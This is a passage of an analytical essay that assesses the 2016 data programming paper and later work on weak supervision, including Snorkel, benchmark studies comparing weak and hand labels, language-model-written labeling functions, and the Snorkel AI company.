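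The source of the gains is less clear. As long as the model estimates that every function is more accurate than chance, data programming and if-then-return can choose different classes for an example only when functions disagree. In the news task, they disagree on about one in 200 labeled examples. Most of the improvement there probably comes from how strongly each label counts in training, since if-then-return treats every label as certain. There is also little evidence for those weights, because only 1.38% of the news candidates had more than one vote.

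A comparison with majority vote would have helped to separate these effects, but the 2016 paper made it only on synthetic data, where each simulated function voted on 10% of examples and had an accuracy between 50% and 100%. On the real tasks, the paper compared data programming with only one other way of turning the functions' votes into labels, if-then-return. The Snorkel paper later supplied part of the missing comparison by including an unweighted average of the votes in its end-model comparisons.

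With LSTM features, data programming raised the news system's precision from 37.68% to 47.47%, while recall fell by about one point. Ratner and colleagues take this as evidence that better labels keep a neural network from overfitting the biases of the rules. Reviewer 2 suspected that random noise in the labels would, if anything, reduce overfitting, but labeling functions tend to repeat their mistakes. The results give less support to the idea that learned features could replace hand-tuned ones. With data programming, the LSTM did better than hand-tuned features in genomics, slightly worse in news, and almost 19 points worse in pharmacogenomics.

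### Would it have won the 2014 competition?

The news task came from the 2014 TAC-KBP Slot Filling challenge, which the US standards agency NIST organized. Given the name of a person or organization, each system had to find missing facts, such as a spouse or a headquarters, in a large collection of news, web and forum text. Ratner and colleagues say data programming would have won the challenge and their LSTM version would have come second.

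Their own group had built the system they were trying to beat, which ranked first among 45 submissions from 18 teams, according to *Incremental Knowledge Base Construction Using DeepDive* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2015). *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (2015) reports that the system's builders labeled 100,000 features by hand after an initial round of distant supervision, and used only entity pairs associated with those features as positive examples.

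The published scores do not directly support the claim. In *Stacked Ensembles of Information Extractors for Knowledge-Base Population*, Rajani, Viswanathan and colleagues (2015) report an F1 of 39.5 for the winning entry, higher than the 37.02 for data programming. The two figures are probably not comparable. Ratner and colleagues averaged scores across relations and used a simpler end model than the one in the competition. The official scoring used a key that combined human assessors' judgments of all teams' answers with the results of a separate manual search.

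The claim of a new winning score makes more sense as an inference from the baseline. If the winning approach scores 35.10 on the paper's own scale, a gain of 1.92 points would have put the same system further ahead. But the paper gives no official score for the new version, and its developers had the advantage of working after the competition. Reviewer 3 also asked whether the people who wrote the functions had seen the correct labels. By 2015, Rajani and colleagues had beaten the competition's winning score, reaching 50.1 on the task by combining the outputs of ten teams' systems.

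### Eight hours of functions or of hand labels

The three systems reused existing rules, so they could not show how quickly a newcomer can write labeling functions. Ratner and colleagues relied instead on the disease-tagging hackathon, where a handful of bioinformatics researchers, without a labeled training set, wrote functions to mark disease names in medical abstracts. In under eight hours they produced a training set, and a model trained on it came within 10 F1 points of a supervised baseline. Ratner and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the earlier step that picks out candidate phrases. Labeling functions cannot recover disease names that this step misses.

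Ratner and colleagues addressed that question with a user study in the 2017 Snorkel paper. They invited 15 researchers, chosen from 33 team applications, to a two-day workshop. All could program in Python, but 40% had little or no experience with machine learning. On the first day, which lasted seven hours, the participants learned to use Snorkel and had 2.5 hours in total to write functions. Their task was to find mentions of married couples in news articles. One participant declined to write functions, which left 14 scores.

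For comparison, the researchers trained models on 15 sets of labels from crowd workers. Each set represented seven hours of work, or about 2,520 labels at the workers' average of ten seconds per label. The participants' models had an average F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for the models trained on hand labels, a relative improvement of 45.5%. The best participant's model scored 48.7, and the best hand-label model 29.5. Eight participants' models matched or beat the hand-label models.

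The paper also reports that participants built models 2.8 times faster. That figure is the ratio of seven hours to 2.5 hours, which excludes the time spent on instruction. It does not measure how long each approach takes to reach the same quality. With instruction included, both approaches took seven hours, so the difference in F1 is more informative.

This is a reasonable answer to Reviewer 2 for a first day's work, though the task was different and crowd workers did the hand labeling. Of the candidates, 8.3% were real mentions of a marriage, so 2,520 labels would include only about 200 positive examples if each label went to a different candidate. Results improve with more hand labeling, and a model trained on the full hand-labeled set scored 54.2, higher than any participant. Snorkel's developers reached the same score with 11 functions of their own.

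## How later work used and tested the method

In 2017 Ratner and colleagues presented Snorkel, the first end-to-end system for data programming, in the same paper as the user study with biomedical researchers. The team developed Snorkel while holding weekly hackathons and office hours at Stanford, and simplified the design after seeing where users got stuck.

Snorkel's users can write labeling functions in ordinary Python or build them from a library of common types. They can also turn a whole database into several functions with one line of code. With a toxicology database, for example, that line creates one function that labels chemical-disease pairs listed under "Causes" as positive and another that labels pairs listed under "Treats" as negative. The generative model then estimates a separate accuracy for each part of the database, whereas plain distant supervision gives every part equal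 weight.

### Snorkel in use

Researchers from Stanford and the US Food and Drug Administration used Snorkel to find chemical reactions in the abstracts of scientific papers. They wanted a database of reactions that the agency could use to predict unknown drug interactions. Distant supervision from an existing reaction database had a precision of 11%. With 16 labeling functions, precision rose to 87%, while recall fell from 41% to 39%.

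A second project, with the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Stanford's hospital, extracted mentions of pain at particular places in the body from clinicians' notes on 5,800 Stanford patients. The earlier method here, a set of text patterns, already worked fairly well, and Snorkel's gain was smaller.

The table shows these two projects and four tasks on public data. Scores are F1 except where marked.

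| Task | Functions | Earlier heuristics | Generative model alone | End model | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions (FDA) | 16 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in health records (Veterans Affairs) | 24 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals causing diseases | 33 | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 11 | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (AUC) | 18 | – | – | 72.0 | 76.2 |
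| Mood of tweets about weather (accuracy) | 102 | – | – | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Ratner and colleagues summarize the results with two averages. The first, a 132% improvement over earlier heuristics, is the mean of four relative gains that range from 13% for pain to 252% for married couples, so it mostly reflects the two tasks where distant supervision did very badly. The second average puts Snorkel within 3.60% of large hand-labeled training sets. It covers only the last four tasks in the table, because neither government project had such a set. The government projects therefore show that labeling functions beat the previous rules, but not that they match hand labels.

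Training an end model usually helped, but on the married-couples task the generative model alone scored about three points higher than the end model.

Reviewer 4 for NIPS had doubted that the 2016 method would carry over to tasks other than text, and the X-ray task partly answers that doubt. Each of the 3,851 cases had an image and a radiologist's written report. The labeling functions took the reports as input, and the end model learned to classify the images from those labels. The end model can therefore use data that would be very hard to write rules about. The functions still need text, though, so a hospital with X-rays but no reports could not have used them.

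*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google adapted Snorkel and applied it to three classification tasks, using labeling functions that drew on knowledge resources the company already had. The aim was to cut development time and cost by an order of magnitude. The adapted system dropped the sampling that had made the generative model slow to fit, and it let the finished classifier use different features from the labeling functions. This matters in a live product because some of the resources behind the labels may be too slow to consult for every request.

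### How many hand labels the functions are worth

Snorkel's users still needed some correct labels, even though they did not label the training data by hand. Ratner and colleagues used a small labeled development set to choose the end models' settings, and participants in the user study could check their labeling functions against one. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether such labels would be more useful as training data.

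They took eight English-language datasets from WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision with ready-made labeling functions. On each dataset, they tested five ways of training an end model on weak labels. The simplest was to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Two others used clean labels to learn how to reweight or correct the weak ones. The last two, one of them called COSINE, trained the model partly on its own predictions.

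All five methods beat the weak labels when the researchers used clean validation labels (correct labels set aside from training) to choose each model's settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation labels came from the labeling functions instead, the methods barely improved on the weak labels. Choosing the settings at random worked about as well as choosing them with those labels.

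Zhu and colleagues then trained models on only the clean labels. With 10 clean examples per class, this beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. For film reviews, which have two classes, that is 20 labels. Classifying relations took 10 to 20 examples per class. For finding names in text, 50 labeled sentences were enough on one dataset and 400 on another. COSINE was better only when there were fewer than about five clean labels per class.

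The weak labels could still be useful as a first stage of training. A model fine-tuned on weak labels and then on clean ones did at least as well as the more elaborate methods. But with 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences), the weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

These results depend on pretrained language models, which were not available to Ratner's team in 2016. An LSTM trained from scratch could not have learned much from 20 film reviews. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of RoBERTa with little pretraining tended to reproduce the labeling functions' mistakes, whereas the fully pretrained version at first learned the correct pattern better than the mistakes. They note that weak supervision may be more useful in languages that have no strong pretrained model.

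All five methods in the study concern the later step of training on already combined labels, so the study does not test the 2016 generative model. It still undermines the idea that a project needs no hand labels. If a team needs a few dozen anyway, the relevant question is how much the labeling functions add to them.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these findings and argued that the benchmark was too easy. On four of six WRENCH datasets, ordinary supervised learning needed fewer than 200 clean labels to match a model trained on both weak and clean labels. They built a new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, from tasks with more classes, rarer classes or more specialized subject matter. Supervised learning needed more than 1,000 clean labels to match the combined approach on both Banking77, where the task is to sort customers' questions to a bank into 77 types,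 and Amazon31, where the task is to sort product reviews into 31 categories.

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Both" means training on the weak labels and then on the clean ones.

| Banking77: clean labels | Both | Clean only | Amazon31: clean labels | Both | Clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 56.5 | 23.6 | 363 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| 125 | 66.7 | 37.8 | 726 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| 250 | 75.2 | 57.1 | 1,451 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
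| 500 | 82.2 | 75.2 | 2,903 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| 1,000 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 5,805 | 79.2 | 79.0 |

On Banking77, the labeling functions are as useful as hundreds of hand labels. On Amazon31, supervised learning also needs many labels to catch up, but it is never far behind. The gap at 1,451 labels is 0.7 points, which would hardly justify the work of writing the functions.

The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues count labels per class and Zhang and colleagues count them in total. Banking77 has 77 classes, so a thousand labels is about 13 per class, which is within the range where Zhu and colleagues saw supervised learning catch up on several tasks.

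The developers of the Banking77 labeling functions had 250 labeled examples to work from. If these are counted in addition to the clean labels in the table, weak supervision loses much of its advantage. With 250 clean labels plus those 250, it reaches 75.2%, the same as supervised learning with 500. If a team can use the same 250 examples both to write the functions and to fine-tune the model, the advantage remains large.

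Weak supervision helped most clearly on Claude9, a set of sentences from online terms of service used to test whether a model can spot eight kinds of unfair clause. More than 90% of the sentences contain none, so labeling a random sample by hand yields few useful examples. A law graduate student wrote the labeling functions with only 24 labeled examples for reference. With 200 clean labels, the model trained on both clean and weak labels had an average F1 of 58.2 across the classes, compared with 34.7 for clean labels alone.

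Better labeling functions also helped. On ChemProt, a set of statements about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues revised the benchmark's functions with advice from a neuroscience PhD student. Some fixes were simple, such as stopping a rule for "not" from matching "notable". Supervised learning then needed about 1,600 labels, instead of 800, to match the F1 score achieved with the functions, although the improvement in accuracy was smaller.

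They also tested whether functions can be reused when the task changes, which Ratner and colleagues had claimed as an advantage over hand labels. They translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English, labeled the translations using only the existing English functions, and trained models in the original languages on those labels. In each language, supervised learning needed more than 1,000 hand labels to match these models.

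This evidence supports the 2016 proposal that experts should write labeling functions, but not its proposal that a model should weight the functions by their estimated accuracy. BoxWRENCH uses a majority vote by default. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with other ways of combining the votes on three datasets, majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method did best overall. Snorkel's model usually matched them or did slightly worse. On Claude9 with 200 clean labels, it scored 55.7 against 58.2 for majority vote. Fine-tuning on clean labels may hide some differences between the methods, but Snorkel's model had no advantage with the fewest clean labels either.

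### Language models as authors and voters

Writing labeling functions takes subject knowledge and programming skill, and language models can supply some of each. In *ScriptoriumWS*, first presented at a 2023 workshop, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, to write the functions. A basic prompt described the task and the form of the function, including how to abstain. Other versions added background, rules of thumb, existing functions or a few labeled examples.

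The generated functions covered far more of the data than human ones, with coverage rising from 40.5% to 100% for spam in text messages and from 25.8% to 100% for married couples. But any function that never abstains has full coverage. One function that Codex wrote for YouTube comments labels anything containing "like", "share" or "watch" as spam and everything else as genuine, although the prompt allowed it to abstain. Labels from the generated functions were less accurate than those from human functions on film reviews (69.1% at best, against 70.6%) and news topics (57.6% against 62.8%), averaged over five ways of combining the votes.

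Huang and colleagues got more consistent results by keeping the labels from human-written functions and using the generated functions only for examples the human-written ones left unlabeled. With the basic prompt, this raised the end model's average F1 on text-message spam from 60.3 to 63.9. The approach still lowered accuracy on news topics, where the human-written functions already covered 69% of the data.

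Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off with GPT-4o, a more capable model from 2024. On Banking77, its labeling functions covered 98% of the examples, compared with 58% for the human-written ones, but their precision was 62%, compared with 81%. On the unfair contract terms, the precision of GPT-4o's functions was 15%, compared with 91% for the human-written ones. Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well a current model would do.

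A language model can also help a person improve the functions. In *DALL*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a labeling system of the same name, in which users build functions from groups of phrases instead of code. For example, a rule might assign the label "against" when a phrase of negation is followed by a phrase of support, which correctly labels "I do not agree with Smith being president." DALL combines the functions' votes with a method that Ratner and others published in 2019. It then uses active learning to pick out the examples most worth a person's attention: those on which a classifier is least certain, the functions disagree most, or all the functions abstain. A language model suggests labels for these examples, along with new phrases and functions.

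Li and colleagues tested DALL with 36 people in four groups of nine. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL's users produced clearly more accurate labels than Snorkel's users, and about as accurate as those from hand labeling or GPT-3.5 alone. On 10,000 tweets, DALL's users reached 85% accuracy in less time than the alternatives needed. In a separate test with 18 of the participants, adding either active learning or the language model gave better results than labeling functions alone. The comparison with Snorkel is more useful now than the one with GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023. In the first half hour, the Snorkel group's accuracy rose quickly and then slowed, which suggests that much of the work is finding examples that existing functions miss.

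The problem closest to the one in the 2016 paper comes from benchmarks for AI systems that turn questions into database queries. Each question has a reference query that is supposed to be right, but many are wrong, and checking them takes an expert. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) treats the correctness of each reference query as the hidden class. Four language models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) write their own queries for each question. Then 44 labeling functions vote on whether the reference is correct, or abstain. Some compare the results of running the queries, some compare the structure of the queries, and some check the reference against the question, for example whether the query for a "how many" question uses a count.

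Snorkel's model combines the votes. A second stage then trains on the 500 cases where that model is most confident, and learns which language model to trust for each kind of query. The training uses no hand labels.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 298 hand-checked questions from a benchmark called BIRD, of which 166 had errors. The full system found the errors with an F1 of 91.9, compared with 88.96 for Snorkel's model alone and 88.95 for a majority vote among the four language models. On a random sample of 200 questions, the scores were further apart, at 85.5, 80.3 and 78.4. The second stage contributed more than the weighted vote did, much as the end model did in most of Snorkel's text tasks. Part of that gain may come from training on the test questions, even without their true labels. When Zhou and colleagues kept those questions out of the training data, the F1 on the 298 questions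 fell to 89.6. Comparing Snorkel's model with the majority vote also does not isolate the value of weighting, because the majority vote used four language models and Snorkel's model combined 44 functions.

Zhou and colleagues estimate from these results that about 37% of the reference queries in BIRD's development set are wrong, and about 27% of those in Spider, another widely used benchmark. They calculate that, with so many errors, BIRD's development set cannot reliably separate the top-ranked system from the next 20. Checking all 1,534 BIRD questions would cost about $51 in language-model fees. The researchers still needed 200 hand-labelled questions from each benchmark to correct the estimates for missed errors and false alarms.

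### Snorkel AI

Ratner and other members of the Snorkel team founded Snorkel AI in 2019. The company first sold software that customers used to label their own data. It has since moved to selling finished datasets and training environments, which are simulated tasks where AI systems practice and receive scores. Human experts help make both. In September 2026 the company raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

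The 2016 paper aimed to save experts' time, whereas Snorkel AI now sells experts' work as part of its product. Labeling functions may still help to produce or check a dataset, but a company can also make one without them, so Snorkel AI's sales do not show how much of the original method remains in use. The company's valuation is also not evidence for the theorems, or for weighting votes instead of counting them equally.
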